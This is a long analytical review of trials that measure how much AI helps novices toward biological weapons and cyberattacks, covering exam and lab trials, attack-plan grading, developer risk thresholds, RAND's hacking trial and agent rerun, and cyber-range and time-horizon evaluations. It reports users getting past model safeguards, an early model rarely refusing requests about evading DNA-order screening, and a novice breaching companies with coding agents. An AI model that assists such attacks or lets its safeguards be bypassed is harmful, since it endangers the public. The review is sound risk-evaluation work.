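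The table shows the main scores that Zhang and colleagues state in figures. The experts could use the internet but not AI.

| Test | Internet only | Internet and AI | Experts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 (best model) |
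| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 (best model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | – | 0.278 | – | 0.211 (best model) |
| ABC-Bench, one of three coding tasks | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology (design problem) | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

AI users did better than controls on seven of the eight tests. On the other, Long-Form Virology, the two groups' scores were statistically similar. This 13-hour problem was the longest task in the study and the most like planning a real project. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI added little because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so the controls already had information they would otherwise have struggled to find. That is plausible, but only about 15 people attempted the problem. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and had to drop three of the ten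 marking criteria for the problem's last part. The result is too weak to show that AI doesn't help with long tasks, but the study's evidence of uplift comes only from the shorter ones.

### A ratio of odds

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also report that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is only about three and a half times as high. The two results are consistent if 4.16 is an odds ratio, and they do label the interval as an odds ratio. Multiplying the odds by 4.16 from a 5% baseline gives an accuracy of 18%, while multiplying the accuracy itself would give 21%. From the same baseline, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27%.

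The gain is large on either scale, but it was measured on few people. The same ten participants produced all the answers on six of the tests. Their many answers give a good estimate of how much AI helped them, but a much poorer one of how much it would help others. Some participants had experience of testing models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of AI than an ordinary beginner would. The coding result is also uncertain, because only fifteen people did each task. The scores of 0.778 and 0.167 match seven successes out of nine and one out of six. On another coding task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

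The large ratio also reflects how badly the controls did. Novices with AI still got nearly three-quarters of the virology questions wrong, and they often didn't know it. When they said they were 100% confident, their accuracy averaged about 0.45, compared with about 0.35 for equally confident controls. AI therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers a little, but an attacker with AI who acted only when certain would still be wrong more often than right.

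### When the model does better alone

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question while the experts had 15 to 30. The experts' low scores also show how hard the questions are. A novice can outscore an expert on this kind of test and still lack most of the expert's knowledge.

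The models often did even better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored nearly twice as high as the novices using AI, and it was also well ahead on LAB-Bench. A novice could do better by copying the model's answers, so the skill barrier to answering such questions has almost gone. One participant reported not having "needed to do much besides asking the model the questions".

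Novices using AI did not get the full benefit of the models. They could lose marks by overruling a correct answer or by choosing the worse of two models. About 83% said they had checked what a model told them, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Comparing novices with the best model is a little unfair, because they had no way of knowing which model that was. On the pathogen test, they matched the average model almost exactly (0.413 against 0.411).

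Because of this gap, uplift can grow even if the models do not improve, as people learn to use them or as software starts to choose between answers for users. The gap also makes a model's own exam score a poor estimate of what a person will achieve with it, and on these tests the score was usually too high.

Humanity's Last Exam was the clearest exception. AI users scored 0.278, compared with 0.211 for the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that human input helps on open-ended questions. But there were only 18 questions, so the difference is about one correct answer. Some participants also found full questions from this exam online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early.

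The study is often cited for another figure, that 89.6% of AI users had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure is the share of cases in which a language model found no mention of such difficulty in the notes participants wrote after each task. This suggests that safeguards rarely stopped people from answering exam questions in 2025, but nobody had asked the models for help with an attack. Safeguards have also tightened since. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reported refusals from nearly every model he tried when he used AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research.

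### Why the gains did not reach the bench

AI roughly quadrupled novices' scores on some written tests, yet in the laboratory trial with 153 beginners it made no significant difference to how many finished. This is partly because a written answer is only the start of an experiment. But nearly half of the AI users who failed to assemble DNA in that trial had made a wrong choice on paper, before their manual skill could matter. Novices with AI also did badly on written tests of molecular biology, the subject that covers DNA assembly. They got about three-quarters of the questions wrong, and it was the one subject in which they scored below experts.

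Another explanation is that the tests asked single questions, while laboratory work is a long chain of steps. This explains why so few people finished, but not why the groups did not differ. Suppose a project depends on five separate decisions, each as hard as a question on the pathogen test. AI users would get all five right 1.2% of the time and controls 0.001% of the time, so a fourfold advantage on one question would become roughly a thousandfold advantage on the project. If laboratory work were just a series of exam questions, the trial would almost certainly have detected the effect.

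The time and feedback that a laboratory gives people probably matter more. The controls in the written tests had 90 minutes for most questions and never learned whether they were right, and their scores barely rose as they worked. The controls at the bench had eight weeks, instructional videos and as many attempts as they liked, and they could see from a dish of dead cells that something was wrong. They could therefore learn on their own much of what the AI group could learn by asking. If so, AI mostly saves a beginner time, which matters less when the deadline is long. This would fit the finding that AI users at the bench succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

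Leaked answers explain much less of the gaps, because two of the largest were on the virology and pathogen tests, whose answers are not public. Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench are public, so participants could have found some answers by searching, and models may have seen them in training.

### Plans for an attack

Trials of planning fall between exam questions and laboratory work. Participants write a plan for making or acquiring a biological weapon, which specialists grade but nobody carries out.

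RAND and OpenAI published the first such trials in early 2024. RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, write plans using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two models. Compared with plans written using the internet alone, those written with one model scored slightly lower and those written with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards on 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts scored 0.88 points higher with AI and students 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the larger gain among experts hints that AI multiplies existing skill.

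By 2025 the gains looked larger. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of Anthropic's trials, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. The institute found no comparable trial from the six other developers it examined. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's 2025 trials as notable, but in groups this small, two or three unusually able people can change the average substantially. Anthropic also reported in March 2025 that even the best plan from an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

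Anthropic then tested biologists with PhDs, who did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as without it. In April 2026 Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview and counted the critical failures in each plan. Plans written with the internet alone had 11.6 on average, those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6 had 6.5, and those written with Mythos Preview had 4.3.

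When plans average 4.3 critical failures, any given plan will still almost certainly not work. But a steady fall in errors can produce a much faster rise in the number of sound plans. If failures occurred at random, about 1 in 670 plans would have none at an average of 6.5, and about 1 in 70 would have none at an average of 4.3. Flawless plans are probably more common than this in both cases, because real errors tend to cluster in the work of weaker planners. These plans matter most for safety, but average scores give little information about them.

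A mid-2026 survey found only 11 controlled trials of AI assistance in biology. Most were too small to give a statistically significant result. Only two took place in a laboratory, and the written trials gave conflicting results on how much AI helps trained people. In one small trial, biologists with graduate training had to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological risk. Those with AI did slightly worse, partly because invented facts in the models' answers misled them. The trials also used different tasks and marking schemes, so there is no good way to pool their results or trace how uplift has changed from one model to the next.

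### From trials to safety decisions

Developers set capability thresholds and attach safeguards to them. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is a High rating, which Fortune (2025) explained as meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. The rating above High is Critical.

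Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before there was proof that novices had crossed the skill barrier. Anthropic was "unable to rule out" uplift at the level of concern from Claude Opus 4, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), and it released the model with stricter safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT Agent High while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" of such uplift. An inconclusive trial therefore leads to more protection, but a High or CB-1 rating is weak evidence about the skill barrier itself. People often quote these ratings as if they showed a measured effect, when they mean only that the company could not exclude a large one.

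The ratings affect who can use a model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research must apply for Mythos.

Once a model has reached the lower threshold, another trial with novices is unlikely to change any decision, because the safeguards already apply. The remaining question is whether the model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns experts. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

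Anthropic still relies on people for that judgment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams worked on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model persistently made errors such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

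These figures are less reliable than a trial's. The 15 days are the graders' guess at what would have happened without AI, and participants are poor judges of what they could have done alone. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic has not said what score would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Both points seem right. Without a stated score, the company can decide where the threshold lies after it has seen the result.

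OpenAI relies more on automated tests. It rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical ratings. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several of the newer evaluations. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support. In another, it carries out several weeks of simulated laboratory work, though OpenAI says it has not yet set a threshold for worrying uplift on this test. The company also asked two experts in pandemic science to play an attacker without specialist knowledge, using a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no safeguards, and they found it weak at inventing new threats. Experts are a poor substitute for real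 beginners, however, because they can't forget what they know when they judge which answers are worth pursuing.

The main advantage of automated tests is speed. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. It found mixed changes in biological capability and no distinct jump. It also found that when OpenAI had switched off the separate filters around the model, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI supplied a corrected version before the release on 17 November, which came too soon for a laboratory trial to have informed the decision.

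The faster approach does not measure how much AI helps a beginner. *Behold Mythos!* reported that even Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons.

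## A hacking trial with 157 people, and its rerun with AI agents

Hacking needs no laboratory, so researchers can test beginners on a complete simulated attack and have an AI agent attempt the same attack alone. RAND did both within a year. In its randomized trial, AI chatbots gave people little measurable help with completing the attacks. When RAND later gave the same challenges to AI agents, they solved all of them.

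### Three attack chains and eight hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps attackers who are below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people worked on security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of them could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so the model gave advice and the person carried it out.

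RAND divided the participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The tasks were capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which players prove they have broken into a practice system by finding a piece of text, the "flag", hidden there. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND arranged them into three attack chains of differing difficulty, each a series of questions that followed an attack from start to finish. Participants had eight hours.

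### Almost nobody finished the harder chains

In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole chain. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. This pattern fits skill levelling, but Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited.

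A rough calculation suggests that the trial could detect only large differences. If the two skill tiers were equally large, splitting each into people with and without AI would make four groups of about 39. If about a third of each group finished the easiest chain, the gap between novices with and without AI would have to reach about 21 percentage points to be statistically significant. The comparison between tiers is even weaker, because if AI helped both equally, their gains would still differ by 13 points or more nearly 40% of the time by chance alone.

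An easy task also leaves skilled people less room to improve. If 85% of technical participants could finish the easiest chain without AI, AI could raise their completion rate by at most 15 percentage points. The harder chains left plenty of room for improvement, but too few people finished them to show who benefits more from AI on a difficult attack.

The failures on the harder chains are still good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable most non-experts to carry out difficult attacks in eight hours. About 78 people had AI, so if it had enabled even a quarter of them to complete a harder chain, about 20 would have done so. The trial was too small to provide good evidence about more modest effects. For example, a rise in the completion rate from 1% to 4% would quadruple the number of capable attackers, but in a group of this size only two or three more people would complete a chain.

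An earlier Meta study, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), also found little effect. Its participants were 31 experts in offensive security and 31 technical employees without that expertise. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported insignificant uplift for both groups. Because everyone used the model in the second hour, practice, tiredness and the change of challenge could all have affected the comparison. RAND's trial avoids this problem by assigning participants at random, and its eight hours are a fairer test of a long attack than one hour.

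### Onboarding and execution

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every task in the chain.

A hypothetical chain of four questions shows how onboarding uplift and execution uplift would appear in a trial's results. Without AI, 60% of the people who reach each question solve it. An AI that provides only onboarding uplift raises this to 90% for the first question and leaves it at 60% for the other three. An AI that provides execution uplift raises it to 70% for all four.

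| Share of all participants who solve | Without AI | Onboarding uplift | Execution uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Questions 1 and 2 | 36% | 54% | 49% |
| Questions 1 to 3 | 22% | 32% | 34% |
| The whole chain | 13% | 19% | 24% |

Users of the onboarding AI have a 30-point lead on the first question, but only a 6-point lead by the end. Users of the execution AI have a 10-point lead on the first question and an 11-point lead at the end. Looking only at the first question would make the onboarding AI seem three times as helpful, though it leads to fewer complete attacks.

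Help getting started may matter more outside a trial, where a curious beginner often gives up after an hour without progress. An AI that gets such people past the first obstacle can increase the number of attempted attacks. RAND therefore recommends that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and that companies prepare for more persistent attackers. However, trials are poorly suited to measuring motivation. A chatbot may keep volunteers going by making the work less tedious, but a criminal who expects to be paid may not need that encouragement.

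The results on later questions are hard to interpret because AI changes who reaches them. If AI gets less skilled people past the first question, more of the AI users who attempt the second will be less skilled. Their success rate may then look no better than the control group's, even if AI helped every one of them. AI could therefore have helped with execution even where the results seem to show that it helped only with onboarding.

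### Finishers are a selected group

The trial's speed figures have a similar problem. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant. Even significant differences would be hard to interpret, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the people who finish with AI may differ from those who finish without it.

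For example, five novices might need 2, 4, 6, 10 and 14 hours to complete a challenge unaided. With an eight-hour limit, only the first three would finish, in an average of four hours. If AI made everyone exactly twice as fast, all five would finish, in an average of 3.6 hours. Comparing only the finishers would give a speedup of 1.1 times instead of 2, because the average with AI includes the two slowest people, who would not have finished without it.

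The bias can also make AI seem to save more time than it does, if bad advice or refusals lead slower AI users to give up and only the quick ones finish. On the easiest chain, AI increased the share of novices who finished, so the first kind of bias is more likely there and 2.2 may be an underestimate. A fairer measure would include everyone and compare the share of each group that had finished after one hour, two hours and so on.

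### Refusals and the deployed product

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer a query. Of those, 40% (a fifth of all AI users, or about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

The trial therefore measured how much a product helps people with its safeguards on, which is probably less than the underlying model could help them. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners used models without safety classifiers, so the weak results in biology and hacking don't measure quite the same thing.

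Estimating how much uplift the safeguards prevented would take a third group, randomly assigned to the same models with their safeguards off. Comparing the people who met refusals with those who didn't would not show this. Participants who get far into an attack have more reason to ask questions that a model refuses, so the people who met refusals may have been the more successful ones.

Safeguards also change between models. OpenAI says in *path to astra* that it has strengthened its protections against cyber abuse with each launch since February 2026. A newer model can be more capable but help an ordinary user less with an attack, so a trial of the 2025 products may overstate or understate how much current models help.

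### Crude attacks by unskilled people

Almost no one could complete RAND's harder chains, so we can learn little from them about simpler attacks. A "script kiddie" is an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's code. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built a benchmark of eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt, and had experts check that each step was feasible. They tested 10 models from four families. Most wrote functionally complete code, and refusals were rare.

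The benchmark also included an experiment in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks, either with code from a model or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks. In a second analysis, which combined the separate results for each task, the difference was not significant. A randomly chosen person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of doing better than one without it (confidence interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no effect. Che and colleagues reasonably attribute the lack of significance to having only eight tasks, but it leaves some doubt about whether the gain would carry over to other attacks.

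They also found signs of skill levelling. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once have often been unlucky and tend to do better next time, whatever help they get. Still, the result is consistent with RAND's finding that AI helped novices make progress, and with the laboratory trial in biology, where beginners with AI got further through most tasks but didn't finish more often.

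### The same challenges, without the people

RAND then tested AI on the challenges without the trial's participants. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model run commands and work through a task by itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and model usage for all the runs cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened minimally, to deal with hung processes.

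| | Trial | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Chatbots from 2025 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as agents |
| Who directed it | Novices and technical participants | RAND researchers |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | The agents solved them all |
| Randomized comparison | Yes | No |

The rerun was not a second trial, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to use the agents or go without, and the model, the software around it and the person in charge all changed at once. The researchers also knew that every challenge had a solution and could recognise when a process had stalled. A real beginner might describe the goal badly, give up too early or fail to install the software. One model also built on progress another model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning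 that partly repaired systems may be easy for the next agent to break into. It also means that not every solution started from an untouched system.

Even so, the rerun is strong evidence, because almost no one working without AI in the original trial completed the harder chains. If 60% of novices could install the agent, give it a goal and keep it running, and it then worked as it did for RAND, the uplift on those chains would be close to 60 percentage points. No plausible difference between the researchers and a typical novice would reduce that to the trial's result. For these challenges, most of the skill barrier is now setting up and supervising a coding tool. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people will find this daunting, but expect it to get easier quickly, partly because chatbots can help with installation.

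RAND has tested people alone, people with chatbots and something close to AI alone, following the three-arm design that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. It has not tested novices with agents. They might do worse than the agent alone if they interfere with it, just as novices in the written biology tests often scored below the best model.

### Chatbots needed a competent user

A university hacking contest helps explain why agents succeeded where people with chatbots had failed. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 contestants in a 24-hour event with 17 new challenges. The contestants could use an AI assistant, and the researchers analysed 2,299 of the messages exchanged with it. They found that the users often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. Novices wrote vague prompts, left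 out necessary context and sometimes repeated the same request in the hope of a better answer.

Tang and colleagues also ran four kinds of autonomous agent on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. The best combination scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed second among the human teams, and cost $96.32. Because an agent writes its own prompts, runs its own commands and reads the results, it avoids the errors a novice makes when passing messages between a chatbot and a computer.

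Agents needed both good software and a capable model to do well. With weaker models, all four kinds of agent did similarly badly. People and agents also struggled with different challenges, so a skilled person could still help with some that agents found hard.

The contest provides mixed evidence on who benefits from chatbots. Experts wrote more detailed prompts and got better results, which suggests that chatbots amplify existing skill. But people who knew little about hacking and a lot about using AI achieved competitive scores, while some with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. A few complete beginners used the assistant to learn what they needed during the event. These skills weren't randomly assigned, so the differences may partly reflect general ability. They still suggest that, with a chatbot, skill in using AI can replace some of the skill in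 hacking, while agents reduce the need for both.

### A finding that expired before publication

The trial tested AI as it stood in August 2025 and ended in January 2026. RAND published the results on 28 May. The follow-up came out four weeks later but describes what AI could do in April. The trial's most reassuring result, that non-experts couldn't complete difficult attacks even with AI, was therefore already out of date when RAND published it.

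The field moves so quickly that this is a general problem rather than a fault in the trial. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI can do reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would have doubled nearly twice between August 2025 and the trial's publication.

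As in the biology trial, the control group's results should stay valid longer, and here they make the findings easy to update. RAND could run each new agent on the same challenges within days and compare its results with the control group's. It would need new volunteers mainly to learn whether novices can direct the agents.

The agents now solve every challenge, so this method can no longer distinguish a good agent from a better one. Sperisen and colleagues think CTF tests in general may be close to this point.

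### From practice challenges to defended networks

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many systems with unrepaired flaws "very soon, if not now". The rerun alone cannot support such a broad claim. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) had already objected, as its title indicates, to treating test results as a measure of danger, and practice challenges favour the attacker in several ways that real crimes do not.

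The designers of a challenge guarantee that it has a solution, so it always makes sense to keep trying, but a real company may have no weakness that the attacker can find. This is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to break into one particular bank, but a much smaller one for someone who will take any victim, because an agent can fail against 99 companies and the attacker still gets a victim if it succeeds against the hundredth. Trying many companies is more attractive when each attempt is cheap.

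The absence of defenders is a bigger gap. In a practice system, an agent can keep trying things with no penalty for being noticed. Suppose each action against a real network has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attack down. An expert who needs 20 actions would escape notice 36% of the time, while an agent that needs 100 would escape notice less than 1% of the time. The trial and error that works well in a practice challenge could therefore be a handicap. Defenders can also use AI, which Sperisen and colleagues note is left out of tests that only measure attack. They call for tests against active defenders, though these would cost more and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

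A criminal also has to make money and avoid arrest. This makes successful crime rarer, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the proportional effect of AI. If AI raises a novice's chance of breaking in from 2% to 80%, and one break-in in ten brings in money without an arrest, the chance of a successful crime also rises fortyfold, from 0.2% to 8%. The increase would be smaller if the people who need AI to break in are also unusually bad at extortion or at covering their tracks, which seems likely.

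Researchers have since addressed some of these objections with more realistic tests. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. However, the network was weakly defended, and AISI cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

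AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the network's design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run without human help, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

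Zero Energy largely refutes the objection that AI can only find weaknesses a designer has left for it, but it does not settle the other objections. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result reflects the model's ability rather than what a novice could do with the public product. RAND's rerun is more direct evidence about novices because it used publicly available models, though its targets were easier.

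Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category, "Elite".

At least one real case resembles RAND's rerun. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported in June that an inexperienced attacker had breached 14 companies with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, which did most of the hacking. The case shows that a novice with agents can get into real companies. But the attacker left serious gaps in his own security, so the agents did not supply the caution an experienced criminal would have had. One known success can't show how often such attempts fail or how many beginners are making them.

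## Expert time and expert forecasts as measures of difficulty

Researchers can get answers faster from experts than from trials with volunteers. They can measure how long professionals need for a task and check whether a model completes it alone, or they can ask experts to predict how much AI will help. Neither method tests novices, so researchers need further assumptions to estimate how much AI lowers the skill barrier.

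### From expert hours to a time horizon

METR developed the time-horizon method for software engineering, and other researchers have applied it to hacking. Researchers record how long a human expert takes to complete each task in a set, then run the model on the same tasks and note whether it succeeds. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the expert's time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten minutes to twenty. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. Researchers who want a stricter standard use the length at which it falls to 80%.

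A standard curve for this purpose is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the expert's time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model tries ten tasks at each of five lengths.

| Expert time | Tasks solved | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 of 10 | 81% |
| 1 hour | 7 of 10 | 68% |
| 2 hours | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 10 | 32% |
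| 8 hours | 2 of 10 | 19% |

The best-fitting curve has h = 2 hours and a slope of b = 1.06, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success slightly more than in half. The 50% horizon is two hours, but the 80% horizon is only 32 minutes. If success fell more steeply, with b = 2, the 80% horizon would be an hour. Converting one horizon into the other therefore requires knowing the slope. A model reported in a headline as able to do "two-hour tasks" may fail at half of them.

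### Models outgrow the tests

The AI safety firm Lyptus Research applied the method to 291 offensive security tasks with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had 50% horizons of about three hours, compared with 30 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus's doubling times of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about fourfold in a year.

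AISI uses the stricter 80% standard. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports, for example, a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks.

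Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. AISI's suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The horizon is estimated from how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so when a model hardly ever fails, its horizon could be 15 hours or 50. AISI doesn't know whether these two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

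There is therefore no reliable time horizon for the strongest models of late 2026. Extending Lyptus's trend from February to December gives about ten hours, which is probably too low given AISI's test results in the spring. AISI's newest results come from its simulated networks instead. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run. These networks are better tests of a whole attack, but AISI had too few of them to calculate a time horizon.

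### How reliable the hours are

A time horizon depends heavily on how much computing the researchers allow. They usually cap the number of *tokens* (short pieces of text) that a model can read and write in each attempt. When Lyptus raised the cap from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If horizons double every 5.7 months, as in the trend, that increase equals ten months of progress, and an attacker can get it immediately by paying for more tokens. AISI caps its tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and says that this cap understates what the models can do. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

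The experts' times are also uncertain. AISI timed people on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. Lyptus had ten experts for 291 tasks, so it can't have had many people attempt each one. AISI also revised its estimate of the time an expert would need for one long task, The Last Ones, from 14 hours to about 20 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

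Errors in the estimated task times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If every task takes half as long as the researchers believe, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is still correct. The doubling time is wrong if the proportional error grows with task length. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 10 minutes to 160 in 20 months, which is four doublings at five months each. If the 10-minute estimate is correct but the 160-minute tasks really take 80 minutes, there were only three doublings, and each took nearly seven months.

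An early attempt shows how much the source of the human times can matter. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used five existing sets of tasks and found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, with horizons doubling about every five months. Many of the times came from hacking competitions, where organisers record how long the fastest team took. A typical expert would need longer, and Peters agreed with a critic that this could be a large part of why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters also listed as limitations that each model had one attempt per task and that AI had helped to estimate the human times.

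An increase from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours in early 2026 would be a thirtyfold rise in about eight months. With a five-month doubling time, the rise would be threefold. Most of the apparent jump must therefore come from differences between the two studies, so the two figures can't be used together to estimate a trend.

### What the novice would still have to do

When researchers test AI on tasks that take experts three hours, they choose the target, write down the goal, set up the computer, check the answer and pay the bill. A novice has to do all of this or find a way around it, so AI completing these tasks does not imply that a novice can now complete them.

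Hours also don't show how much skill a task takes. AISI partly addresses this by sorting its tasks into four tiers by who could normally solve them. Of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time, 18 are for technical non-experts, such as a data analyst with little knowledge of security. Another 25 are for apprentices with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 are for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight are for experts with more than ten.

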